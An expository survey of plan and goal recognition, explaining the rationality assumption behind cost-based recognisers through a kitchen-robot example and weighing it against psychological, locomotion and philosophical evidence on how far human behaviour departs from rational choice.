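# Human irrationality and hidden goals in plan recognition: when a person can be modelled as a rational agent

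## What a plan recogniser assumes about the person it watches

Plan recognition is the task of inferring, from what someone does, what they want to achieve and how they intend to do it. Computer scientists have studied it since the 1970s, and it is useful wherever a machine has to anticipate people. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020) lists elder care, crime prevention, teaching and traffic monitoring among its applications. The observer is the system or person that watches and infers, and the actor is the person or agent being watched.

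Suppose a household robot has to infer whether a cook is about to make fried eggs, boiled potatoes or soup, so that it can lay out the right things. The cook fills a pot with water, which makes fried eggs unlikely but leaves potatoes and soup open. Then the cook reaches for an onion, and soup becomes more likely than potatoes. A person watching would reason this way without noticing, but a machine needs the premises written down. Most of them are about the cook, who is assumed to want one of the three dishes, to know where things are, and not to fill a pot with water for no reason. The last premise is a form of the rationality assumption, which holds that an actor tends to choose easier or better ways to reach a goal. Real people forget, hesitate, follow habits and sometimes hide what they are doing, so it is far from obvious that the assumption describes them accurately.

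Mirsky, Keren and Geib (2026), in their tutorial *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, distinguish three tasks that have all been called plan recognition. Activity recognition turns a noisy stream of sensor data into labels such as "chopping". Goal recognition infers the actor's goal from a sequence of discrete observations. Plan recognition in the strict sense also recovers the structure of the plan, including the steps still to come. They advise against the term "intent recognition" ("Don't use this term") because philosophers, soldiers and lay people each mean something different by it. Most of the systems discussed below do goal recognition, even if their titles use another term.

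### Three settings

How much an observer can infer from an action depends on the actor's attitude to being watched. In keyhole recognition, the actor behaves as if nobody were watching, either because they do not know or because they do not mind. A cook usually behaves this way around a familiar robot. In intended recognition, the actor helps the observer, for instance by holding up the onion for the robot to see. In adversarial recognition, which Pereira calls obstructed and other authors call deceptive, the actor tries to hinder the inference. Someone preparing a surprise dinner might boil potatoes in plain view to draw attention away from the cake in the oven.

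Masters and Vered (2021), in *What's the Context?*, a survey of the assumptions behind goal recognition, add that these labels describe the situation from the observer's side. An observer built for the keyhole setting keeps taking actions at face value after the actor starts pretending, and deception researchers call such an observer naive. If a paper does not mention the setting, its method almost certainly assumes the keyhole one, in which the actor is indifferent to the observer.

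### Why rationality replaced the plan library

In 1978, Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson set out plan recognition as a problem between psychology and artificial intelligence. The observer had to infer the goal from a sequence of actions and arrange the actions into a structure of goals and subgoals. For the next three decades, most systems did this with a plan library, a stored collection of known ways to reach each goal.

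Kautz and Allen's 1986 recogniser worked on cooking plans. Its library defined making a pasta dish as making noodles, boiling them and making a sauce, and fettuccine marinara as the special case where the noodles are fettuccine and the sauce is marinara. The program looked for the smallest set of top-level activities that would account for all the observed steps, so it explained making noodles and making a sauce as one dish rather than two. It used no probabilities, so it could not take into account that some dishes are more common than others.

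Plan libraries are fast and, by Pereira's account, accurate, but somebody has to write them and anticipate every way people might reach every goal. If a cook makes soup in the kettle and the library has no entry for that, the recogniser will fail to identify the plan.

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the observer's plan library with a domain model, which lists the facts that can hold in the world and the actions the actor can take, with what each action requires, changes and costs. An automated planner, a program that searches for action sequences leading to a goal, can use such a model to generate plans on demand.

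A domain model, however, only settles what is possible. It allows a plan for fried eggs in which the cook fills a pot with water, empties it again and then fetches the frying pan. If the observer had to take every such plan seriously, hardly any action would count against any goal. The library had kept silly plans out by not containing them. Ramírez and Geffner instead used optimality to exclude them, replacing the library's plans for a goal with the optimal plans for it, since these represent what a "perfectly rational agent" might do. Sardina, in *Goal-Intention Recognition*, likewise says that assuming a rational actor makes the overhead of a library unnecessary. The field thus adopted the assumption as a substitute for knowledge about how people go about things, without first establishing that people behave that way.

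The 2009 test kept a goal if at least one optimal plan for it included the observed actions, and otherwise ruled it out. In one of the paper's examples, an agent starts in room A of a building and may be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees it move from A to B and later from F to G. At least one shortest route to I and one to K include both moves, but no shortest route to C does, so the test rules out C. The test's weakness is that one wasted step can rule out the true goal.

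According to Masters and Vered, two other groups independently thought of generating plans on demand. One was Pattison and Long, and the other was Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, cognitive scientists whose 2009 article *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* gave the approach its other name. Inverse planning means asking which goals or beliefs would have led a planner to act as the actor did.

### From cost to probability

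The repair came a year later. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, rank the goals instead of striking them out. They start from Bayes' rule, where G is a goal and O the observed actions:

P(G | O) = α × P(O | G) × P(G)

P(G) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the actor has done anything. P(O | G) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing these actions from someone who has that goal. The constant α makes the results add up to one. The prior has to be supplied from outside, and the likelihood is the difficult term to work out.

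For the likelihood they use a Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely. Applied to whole plans, it makes the probability of a plan with cost c proportional to exp(−βc), where the parameter beta (β) sets how strongly cost matters. Adding up the probabilities of all possible plans would be laborious, so Ramírez and Geffner keep only two for each goal: the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that does not. The cost of the former minus the cost of the latter is the cost difference, Δ. The two probabilities then stand in the ratio exp(−βΔ), and since they must add up to one,

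P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

A planner has to run twice for each goal to compute the two costs. If the costs are equal, the likelihood is one half. It is lower when the observed actions are a detour and higher when avoiding them would have been a detour. If every possible plan for the goal includes the observed actions, the likelihood is 1.

In the kitchen example, suppose that there are no potatoes in the house and that eggs and soup are equally likely beforehand. The cook crosses the room and takes the stockpot from the cupboard. For soup, a saucepan on the same shelf would have worked equally well, so the cost difference is 0. For eggs, the stockpot is useless, and any plan that includes it has four wasted steps: crossing the room, taking the pot, putting it down and crossing back. The cost difference is 4. With beta at 1, the likelihoods are 0.5 for soup and 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 0.018,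 for eggs. Dividing each by their sum gives soup a probability of about 0.97 and eggs 0.03. With beta at 0.1, the likelihood for eggs rises to about 0.40, and the probabilities become 0.55 and 0.45. The robot can therefore be confident enough to set out soup bowls if beta is 1, but it learns almost nothing from the same action if beta is 0.1.

Beta therefore represents how rational the observer assumes the actor to be. At zero, the actor behaves at random, every likelihood is one half, and the observer's priors don't change. As beta grows, the probability of any goal that requires a detour approaches zero, provided some other goal requires none, and the formula approaches the strict test of 2009. Beta's value also depends on the unit of cost. If a step takes ten seconds, a beta of 1 per step is a beta of 0.1 per second. The 2010 paper describes beta only as "a positive constant". *A Probabilistic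 Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) includes a simplified version of the same model and sets the corresponding parameter to 1.

Ramírez and Geffner illustrate the advantage of the softer rule with an example called Noisy Walk. An agent sets out from the middle of the bottom row of an 11 by 11 grid towards one of six goals. Straight moves cost 1 and diagonal moves √2. The agent's wandering path fits no shortest route to any goal, so the 2009 test would have ruled out all six. After six steps the cost difference is about 3.2 for goal A and 0.8 for goal C, so the formula rates C as more likely than A. By step 11 it rates E as the most likely goal, and the agent ends up there.

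A smaller example shows why the formula compares the observed actions with plans that avoid them. An agent that can move only horizontally or vertically starts by going up. One possible goal is straight above it, and two others are above and to either side. Going up is on a shortest route to all three, so the strict test cannot distinguish them. But an agent heading for either side goal could have started sideways without lengthening its route, whereas any first move other than up would have been a detour for an agent heading for the goal straight above. The formula therefore favours that goal, as most onlookers would.

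The paper acknowledges a drawback of keeping only the lowest-cost plan that contains the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. Suppose four plans for a goal tie for the lowest cost, and only one contains the observed actions. Ignoring higher-cost plans, the Boltzmann model gives those actions a probability of one in four, while the formula gives them one in two. A wrong inference can therefore come from the approximation even when the actor has behaved exactly as the Boltzmann model predicts.

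The 2010 experiments included a kitchen, in which the observer had to infer whether the actor was making breakfast, lunch or dinner from the objects taken and the appliances used. With an optimal planner and a tenth of the actions visible, the true goal was among the top-ranked goals in 88% of the problems. With half of the actions visible, it always was. These are good results for suboptimal behaviour, but the behaviour was sampled from plans, not recorded from people cooking, so they are weak evidence about erratic people. *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (2023) later used recordings of people making brownies, eggs and sandwiches.

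### Three meanings of "rational"

Ramírez and Geffner use "rationality" in different senses in their two papers, and Masters and Vered find that the word regularly causes confusion.

In the strictest sense, a rational actor always follows an optimal plan. The 2009 test requires this. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) still treats optimal plans as the most rational ones. By this standard, a cook who makes two trips to the fridge when one would have been enough is not rational.

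The weaker sense, which Masters and Vered prefer, is sensitivity to cost. Lower-cost plans are more likely, but higher-cost ones still happen. The 2010 formula requires only this, and *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) similarly describes the cost-based approach as taking near-optimal behaviour as the evidence for a goal. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, give the general reason for including chance in such a model. If the same history always leads to the same action, the actor cannot make mistakes, and people often do. In the Boltzmann model, though, high-cost mistakes are rare, and a mistake recurs only because its cost is low.

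An actor can also be called rational if the behaviour is sensible given the actor's own beliefs and costs. A cook who wrongly believes that the salt is in the left-hand cupboard acts rationally by looking there first, as does one who hates scrubbing the stockpot and so makes the soup in two small pans. Both look wasteful to a robot that knows where the salt is and counts only steps. Masters and Vered note that researchers usually judge an actor's optimality by the observer's costs. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) reproduces this mismatch in simulation by giving the actor a private cost map. The actor computes an optimal path on the map but can look suboptimal to an observer without it.

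Evidence about people bears on these senses differently. If people take detours, that refutes strict optimality, but it counts against cost-sensitivity only if the detours are large and common. It may not count at all against the claim that people act sensibly given their own beliefs and preferences, which nobody can test without some independent knowledge of what those were.

The term "noise" is also ambiguous. Ramírez and Geffner use it for suboptimal behaviour, while Masters and Vered reserve it for observations of things that never happened. A robot that mistakes a cook's ladle for a spatula needs a better camera, but if the cook really picks up the spatula by mistake, the robot needs a better model of how cooks behave.

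### The assumptions that come along with it

Masters and Vered identified 20 assumptions that recur in goal recognition, many of them unstated, and worked out which ones apply when a paper does not address the issue. The main defaults follow.

| Subject | Default assumption | What a kitchen may bring |
|---|---|---|
| World | Discrete states; nothing changes except through the actor | Continuous movement; a pot that boils over |
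| Actions | Each has one certain result | A dropped egg usually breaks |
| Company | The actor is alone | Two cooks share the stove |
| Domain model | The observer knows it | Some appliances are new to the robot |
| Timing | All observations are in before the inference starts | The robot must help while the cook is still cooking |
| Observations | Some actions go unseen, but every reported action took place | A camera reports an action that never happened |
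| Goals | The actor has one goal and keeps it | The cook makes two dishes, or gives one up |
| Priors | All goals are equally likely | The cook has eggs every morning |
| Setting | Keyhole | The cook helps, or pretends |
| Choice | The actor is sensitive to cost | The cook acts from habit |
| Knowledge | Actor and observer share one model | The cook misremembers where the salt is |
| Observer | It makes no errors of reasoning | The onlooker is a tired person |

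Of the assumptions in the table, people break the one about goals most casually. A cook starts on soup, finds that there is no stock and settles for eggs. An observer that allows only one fixed goal has to explain the whole sequence by a single dish, so the abandoned soup looks like a long, pointless detour on the way to eggs. Baker and colleagues explored changing goals as early as 2005, and in 2021 Masters and Vered knew of no other work that handled them explicitly.

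The 20 assumptions leave out a basic one, that the actor's true goal is on the observer's list. Masters and Vered raise it only at the end, as an idea for future research, but Pereira's formal definition of the problem requires the set of candidate goals to include the correct one. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) also works from a finite set of candidates, and *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) adopts the 2009 formulation, in which the set of possible goals is given. Such a set can be large. The kitchen in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* has more than 1,000 combinations of starters, main dishes and desserts. A large set does not remove the difficulty, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals. If the cook is making pancakes and pancakes are not listed,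 the robot will still rank eggs, potatoes and soup, possibly with confidence.

The shared model matters most for the rationality assumption. When actor and observer know the same facts and assign the same costs to actions, the observer can ask, in Masters and Vered's words, "If I were performing those actions, what would I be trying to achieve?" What is sensible to the actor is then also sensible to the observer. This is seldom true when a machine observes a person, so the machine needs a separate model of what the person believes.

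Masters and Vered also report that a new method usually starts close to all of the field's defaults, and that later papers relax one or two at a time. A person in a kitchen may depart from several at once. The same cook may misremember where the salt is, change dishes halfway and fill the kettle out of habit on the way in. When a recogniser gets such a cook wrong, irrationality is only one possible reason.

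## How far people's behaviour departs from rational choice

A cook can waste a step by picking up the wrong lid by accident, putting potatoes in the only large pot before realising that the soup needs it, opening an empty cupboard in the belief that the salt is there, or walking the long way round the table out of habit. An observer that only counts steps cannot tell these causes apart. The difference matters because accidents tend to cancel out over a long sequence of actions, whereas a habit biases the inference in the same direction every time. The Boltzmann model's beta suits accidents much better than habits.

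Psychologists have studied all of these departures, mostly in tasks where the person's goal is clear, because measuring a departure from the best choice requires first establishing what the person was trying to do.

### Random error

The simplest way to measure random error is to ask people the same question twice. In a study published in 1994, the economists John Hey and Chris Orme asked 80 people to choose between the gambles in each of 100 pairs, then repeated the questions in a second session. About a quarter of the answers changed. If a person picks the gamble they prefer with probability p each time, the answer changes with probability 2p(1 − p), so a quarter corresponds to a p of about 0.85. The Boltzmann model with beta at 1 gives this probability when the two options differ in utility by about 1.7.

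That calculation treats every pair as equally hard. Under the Boltzmann model, people should err often when the options are almost equally good and rarely when one is plainly better. But errors are not always rare when they should be. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, introduced choices13k, a set of about 13,000 problems in which people online chose between two gambles and were paid according to one of their choices. Some problems included a dominated gamble, which is never more likely than the other to pay at least a given amount and for some amounts is less likely, so an attentive person should reject it. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) found in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* that answers to these problems shifted towards an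 even split between the two gambles.

Researchers suspected that the online choices in choices13k were noisier than laboratory choices. To test this, they added structured noise to the output of a neural network trained on laboratory choices. The noisy network predicted the online choices better than any other model that had not been trained on choices13k. The rate of random error therefore depends on the setting as well as the person. Someone clicking through gambles online for a small payment may be much more careless than someone cooking their own dinner.

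### Limited planning

Board games suit the study of planning because the goal is clear. When someone who wants to win makes a weak move, the cause is a failure of planning or attention, not a different aim. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, by van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), uses four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board until one of them has four in a line. The rules are simple, but there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions.

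The researchers built a computer model of a limited player. The model quickly scores each position by its patterns of pieces, explores the most promising continuations, drops those that look poor and sometimes overlooks a pattern. They fitted it to 40 people who played against each other, and it correctly predicted 40.8% of the moves held back for testing. In further tasks, it predicted people's choices better than an "oracle" that always made an objectively correct move. A plan recogniser that uses an optimal planner models the actor as something close to this oracle.

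According to the fitted model, players looked four to six moves ahead but planned the later moves only loosely. A version of the model that stops searching sooner gives lower estimates. Thirty people who practised over five sessions gained about 90 Elo points, a measure of playing strength used in chess. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. The same trends appeared among 1,000 users of a mobile app. When another 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, they planned further ahead with more time but played no better, perhaps because they also overlooked more.

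A model of the actor that fits a beginner may therefore not fit the same person a few weeks later. Planning only a few minutes ahead also leads to mistakes in which each step makes sense at the time but not for the whole task. For example, a cook might fill the only large pot with potatoes when another part of the dinner will need it.

### False belief and forgetting

In 1986 the anthropologist Willett Kempton reported that some Michigan residents he had interviewed thought a thermostat works like a tap, so that a higher setting heats the house faster. In fact it only sets the temperature at which the heating switches off. He estimated that between a quarter and a half of Americans held the tap theory. People who hold it may turn the dial to 30 °C when they want 20 °C, which is sensible given what they believe. An observer that assumes the setting is their goal will conclude they want a very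 hot room.

Even in the laboratory, where researchers state the facts in writing, people may not act on them. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports a contest in which teams studied people's choices in 210 gambling problems and then predicted the choices in 60 more. People changed their choices after seeing how earlier gambles had turned out, even when they had been told the exact odds and could learn nothing new from the outcomes. This conflicts with the usual assumption in theories of risky choice that people understand and believe the odds they read.

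Plonsky and colleagues also compared several theories on 48 problems in which people had not yet seen any outcomes. Each theory's score was the number of people whose choices would have to be averaged to predict the next person's choice as well as the theory did. BEAST, a model that grew out of research on learning from feedback, scored about 15, compared with about 7 for the best version of prospect theory, the standard psychological account of risky choice. This is only indirect evidence of disbelief, because BEAST differs from its rivals in other ways and its developers had calibrated it on more kinds of problem.

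People tend to forget things at predictable points. Michael Byrne and Susan Bovair (1997) studied postcompletion errors, in which someone achieves their main goal and forgets a remaining step, such as taking their bank card from the machine after collecting the cash. In their experiments, the error depended on how much people had to hold in memory. An observer can't tell from this omission whether the person wanted the card back.

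### Systematic bias

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave the best-known demonstration of systematic bias in 1979, using 20 choices between pairs of gambles. In one problem, 80% of respondents preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. When Kahneman and Tversky divided both chances of winning by four, 65% of the same respondents preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000.

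Each answer is reasonable alone, but together they contradict expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Under this theory, people can value money however they like, as long as they weight each outcome's value by its probability. Write u(x) for the value of winning x, and set the value of winning nothing to zero. The first preference means that u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000). The second means that 0.2 × u(4,000) is greater than 0.25 × u(3,000), so, multiplying by four, 0.8 × u(4,000) is greater than u(3,000). No way of valuing money satisfies both inequalities, but at least 45% of the respondents must have given both answers.

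Psychologists have had trouble repeating many famous experiments, but they have largely replicated the 1979 study that introduced prospect theory. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, with the sums converted to local currencies. The results held for 94% of the questions and for 12 of the 13 comparisons between them, though some effects were weaker.

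Kahneman and Tversky chose their questions to expose violations, however, so the answers do not show how often people violate the theory in general. The Choices13k dataset covers a far wider range of problems. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's choices on 9,831 of these problems with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value, meaning the average payoff over many plays. The correlation was only 0.48.

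The departure from rational choice is smaller than that figure suggests. Liu and colleagues also report a mean squared error of 0.258, which is consistent with that figure only if each problem counts as a 0 or a 1, according to which gamble most people chose. If so, the error is the share of problems in which the majority went against the rule, and the majority chose the higher expected value in about 74% of all the problems.

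People's walking routes provide evidence of bias outside the laboratory. In a 2021 study described in MIT's *How the brain navigates cities*, Christian Bongiorno, Carlo Ratti and colleagues analysed GPS traces from more than 14,000 pedestrians going about their daily lives. The further people had to go, the more they strayed from the shortest route. They also tended to choose different routes when the start and destination were swapped. Distance alone cannot explain that, because a route is equally long in both directions. The researchers attribute it to people favouring streets that point towards their destination, and which streets do so depends on the starting point.

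A bias can matter even if it doesn't make a person's plan less efficient. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, imagine someone who can reach the grocery by two equally quick routes and always takes the one through the park. If this person sets off the other way, they are probably going somewhere else. A recogniser can infer this if it models the person's habit, but not if it compares only route lengths.

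### Missing the highest expected value need not be irrational

*Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) defines rational choice relative to what the outcomes are worth to the person choosing. A rational person can therefore prefer a sure £45 to a coin toss for £100 or nothing, even though the toss has the higher expected value, £50. An extra pound usually matters less to people the more they have. If the value of money grows with its square root, for example, the £45 is worth about 6.7 and the toss 5, so taking the £45 is rational. Preferring the safer option for this reason is called risk aversion, and expected utility theory permits it.

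Peterson and colleagues used a neural network to find the way of valuing money that best fitted the choices13k data, while still weighting values by the stated probabilities. It predicted the majority's choice in 81% of the problems, compared with 74% for expected value. Allowing people to distort the probabilities as well, as prospect theory does, raised this only to 82%. A network free to take everything about both gambles into account reached 85%. Most of the improvement over expected value therefore came from letting people value money in their own way.

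There are two reasons not to conclude that people are nearly rational. First, the fitted values treat gains and losses differently, whereas textbook expected utility theory is based on a person's total wealth. Second, the sums in such experiments are small. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if someone would turn down a coin toss to lose $100 or gain $110 however rich or poor they were, the theory implies that they would also turn down a toss to lose $1,000 or gain any sum. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so caution over small sums probably has some other source, such as a special dislike of losses.

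Much of the last step, from 82% to 85%, came from letting the value of one gamble depend on what the other offered. A recogniser that assigns each action a fixed cost cannot represent this dependence. For example, if a cook finds the saucepan attractive only when the alternative is the heavy stockpot, no single cost for using the saucepan will be right.

### Movement that is close to optimal

The strongest evidence that people do minimise costs comes from walking over short distances. Brown, Seethapathi and Srinivasan (2020), in *A unified energy optimality criterion predicts human navigation paths and speeds*, first measured the cost. They had 17 people walk in circles of different sizes at different speeds and calculated the energy used from the oxygen and carbon dioxide in their breath. In watts per kilogram of body weight, the result was close to

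2.20 + 1.21v² + 0.97ω²

where v is walking speed in metres per second and ω is the rate of turning in radians per second. Dividing by v gives the energy used per metre, which is lowest at 1.35 metres per second on a straight line and at about 1.0 on a circle with a radius of one metre. When Brown and colleagues then let people walk as they liked, every one of them slowed down as the circles got smaller, and nearly all the chosen speeds cost within 2% of the minimum.

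The same energy formula, extended to sideways steps and changes of speed, predicted the paths people took between two doorways in an earlier experiment. Those paths curve gently and are longer than necessary, because sharp turns use energy. A robot that counted only distance would judge them suboptimal. By the same formula, a cook at a counter should sidestep to reach something less than 0.8 metres away but turn and walk to anything further, so a cook who turns is probably not going to the nearest jar.

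This evidence is strong because the researchers measured the cost separately, instead of adjusting it until the behaviour looked optimal. But "within 2% of the minimum" is a looser standard than it sounds. By the formula above, any speed between about 1.1 and 1.65 metres per second on a straight line meets it. Where the cost curve is this flat, people can vary their behaviour a good deal with little effect on the cost, so an observer learns little from what they choose.

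Other studies support this. In *Human locomotion over obstacles reveals real-time prediction of energy expenditure*, people facing an obstacle for the first time chose the manoeuvre that used less energy, and they made this choice by sight before they reached the obstacle. *Optimization of energy and time predicts dynamic speeds for human walking* explains how people speed up and slow down during a walk by assuming that they try to save both time and energy.

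People don't always move in the way that uses the least energy. In their review *Behavioural energetics in human locomotion*, McAllister, Chen and Selinger (2025) note that cyclists choose to pedal much faster than the most economical rate, although this uses only about 5% more energy. People walking downhill give up some of the help from gravity, apparently to stay stable. The theory could account for this if it assumed that people optimise stability as well as energy, but with enough such additions any movement would count as optimal.

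### Simple rules and the cost of thinking

The economist Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that people have bounded rationality. They choose sensibly within the limits of their knowledge, memory and time, and often settle for the first option that is good enough. Two later research programmes built on this idea in different ways.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that simple rules can be both quick and accurate when they suit the environment, a match he calls ecological rationality. One such rule, take-the-best, can be used to judge which of two cities is larger. It goes through clues in order of reliability, such as whether a city is the national capital, and stops at the first clue on which the two cities differ. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested the rule in 1999 on 20 sets of real-world data. On cases not used to fit the methods, it was right 71% of the time,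 against 68% for multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues. With limited data, the regression had fitted chance patterns in the sample.

This shows that ignoring information can be sensible, but not that people follow any particular rule. Gigerenzer and his colleagues proposed the priority heuristic for choices between gambles. A person using it first compares the gambles' worst outcomes, then their probabilities if the outcomes are similar, and finally the best outcomes. In the comparison by Plonsky and colleagues, the heuristic's predictions were the least accurate, partly because they are all-or-nothing. It still came last when a learning algorithm used it as one input among several.

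BEAST did much better by combining expected value with several simpler tendencies. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) lists four of them: avoiding immediate regret, making the worst outcome as good as possible, raising the chance of a gain rather than a loss, and treating all outcomes as equally likely. People seem to favour the better option, with other considerations biasing their choices in regular ways.

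The second programme is resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020. It asks which way of thinking would serve a person best once thinking itself has a price. Among the mental procedures h that a brain can carry out, the resource-rational one maximises

E[utility of the result of h] − E[cost of carrying out h]

where E stands for the expected value. A cook who spent a minute working out the best order in which to fetch the pot and the onion would lose more time than the plan could save. Ratti describes pedestrians' routes in similar terms, as "close enough to the shortest path" and very simple to compute.

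The theory has the same weakness as the energy accounts of walking. Nobody can directly observe how much effort thinking takes, so a researcher can often assume an amount that makes a given mistake look worthwhile. Lieder and Griffiths treat the theory as a method for proposing and revising explanations, not as a claim that people always use their minds optimally. The results on time pressure in four-in-a-row fit the theory only in part, since players planned further when they had more time but gained nothing from it.

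How far people depart from rational choice also depends on the difficulty of the task. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, analysed more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 two-player games. People's ability to choose the best response and to reason about the other player depended on the game's complexity, so a model that assigns each person a single level of rationality would not capture this variation.

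### Whether having a goal requires being rational

Some philosophers hold that no experiment could show people to be thoroughly irrational, because attributing goals to a thoroughly irrational person makes no sense. If they are right, a goal recogniser has to assume rationality whatever psychologists find.

Donald Davidson developed the argument in the 1970s. Suppose the cook carries a pot to the tap. This is evidence of wanting water only if the cook believes that water comes out of taps and tends to do what seems likely to get them what they want. The observer sees neither the belief nor the desire. With no restriction on either, any goal would fit any behaviour. The cook might want fried eggs and believe that eggs come out of taps. So the observer has to assume that the cook's beliefs are mostly true and consistent with each other, and that the actions mostly follow from them. Davidson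 called this the principle of charity. He thought that where an observer can find no such pattern, there is no reason to speak of beliefs and desires.

Daniel Dennett reached a similar view by considering how we predict behaviour. We take what he called the intentional stance when we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. He held that having beliefs and desires consists in being predictable in this way.

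In 1981, L. Jonathan Cohen applied a related idea to the experiments. He argued that our standards of good reasoning ultimately rest on people's considered intuitions, which come from the same ability that the experimenters claimed was defective. He concluded that mistakes in the laboratory can show only that something interfered with this ability, much as a slip of the tongue shows a lapse in speaking rather than ignorance of the grammar.

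Stephen Stich objected that we often attribute mistakes to one another without difficulty. For example, a boy selling lemonade at 12 cents a glass receives a quarter and hands back 11 cents instead of 13. We can say that he wanted to give the right change but got the subtraction wrong, without finding beliefs that would make 11 cents correct. Stich concluded that we understand people by their likeness to ourselves, including our typical errors, and that perfect rationality has little to do with it. Dennett replied that there may be no fact about exactly what the boy believed when he made the mistake. Even so, the boy's goal is clear, and the goal is what a plan recogniser needs to infer.

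Some people endorse bad reasoning even after reflection, which is a problem for Cohen's appeal to considered intuition. Stich and Richard Nisbett had raised the same problem in 1980 against a similar view held by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Many people think that a run of reds at roulette makes black more likely, and would still say so after careful thought. If considered intuition sets the standard, this fallacy becomes a rule of good reasoning for them. Cohen's distinction would in any case be little help to an observer, who has to deal with what the cook does today rather than what the cook could do under ideal conditions.

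Christopher Cherniak's "minimal rationality" keeps the plausible part of the charity argument. He argued that to have beliefs and desires, a person must make some of the sound inferences that follow from them and take some of the appropriate actions, but need not do so in every case. Nobody could make every such inference. Testing every combination of true and false to see whether 138 independent beliefs are consistent would take longer than the age of the universe, even for a computer that tested each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton.

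The experiments support Cherniak's view. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents broke the rules of expected utility, yet they clearly wanted to win money. The four-in-a-row players missed good moves while trying to win. In both cases the behaviour was orderly enough for the goal to make sense, but far less orderly than optimality requires. The argument from charity therefore justifies assuming some coherence across a person's actions as a whole, but not that each action is efficient or that beta has any particular value.

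### What this implies for different tasks

It is reasonable to assume that someone crossing a room to a door is sensitive to cost. The route is short and visible, and the walker has had years of practice and feels the effort. The observer's measure of cost must include turning as well as distance. The assumption is weaker for longer journeys. Pedestrians stray further from the shortest route the further they go, so a beta fitted to people crossing rooms will probably be too high for people crossing a city.

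Software users are harder to model as rational, because they often cannot see what a command will do and a wasted click takes almost no effort. Wai-Tat Fu and Wayne Gray found in 2004 that even experienced users stick to inefficient procedures, especially familiar ones that work in many situations and show progress at every step. A recogniser should therefore allow for detours, including ones the same person repeats. When a user opens the wrong menu, it should also allow for the possibility that they are mistaken about where the command is before inferring that they have changed goals. How far ahead users plan is less certain, since the best measurements come from a board game.

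The assumption that people choose the highest expected return is weakest for decisions about money. People differ in how much risk they accept, the value of an option can depend on what else is on offer, and the results of a decision may take years to appear. Even a choice that looks lazy may be a good one. Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 methods of choosing investments in 2009 and found that none consistently beat dividing the money equally. If a client of a savings app splits a deposit evenly between four funds, the split doesn't show whether the client thought hard about risk or not at all.

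## Why people's habit of reading others as rational is weak support

Computer models that assume a roughly rational actor reproduce the judgments people make about one another's goals, often very closely. This is a common defence of the assumption, but it is weak because onlookers can be wrong. In 1980 the psychologists Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green asked students to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube. Many drew a path that kept curving, although the ball goes straight. A program could reproduce those drawings and still get the ball's path wrong, just as a rational-agent model can match onlookers' judgments and still misdescribe how people act.

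The defence therefore also depends on the premise that people usually read one another correctly. Most of the experiments supporting the defence could not test that premise, because they involved no real person with a goal.

### Aliens in a maze

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. The researchers told them the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for one of three lettered goals. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

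The ratings depended on whether the alien could have avoided a detour. When the wall was solid, an alien going round it might have been heading for either A or B on the far side. When the wall had a gap and the alien went round anyway, people rated B lower, because the gap offered a shorter way to B.

In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer stretch of each path and judged which goal the alien had had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien make up to four journeys and predicted its route from a new starting point. The researchers compared the average judgments with four models, which all use the Boltzmann rule but differ in what they assume about goals. These are the correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match:

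| Assumption about the goal | Judging while watching | Judging in retrospect | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever the last step was towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best figure in each column is impressive, but no single model has the best figure in all three. The model with one fixed goal, the usual assumption in goal recognition, does worst in all three. So these experiments do not favour the standard recogniser even as a description of how onlookers infer goals.

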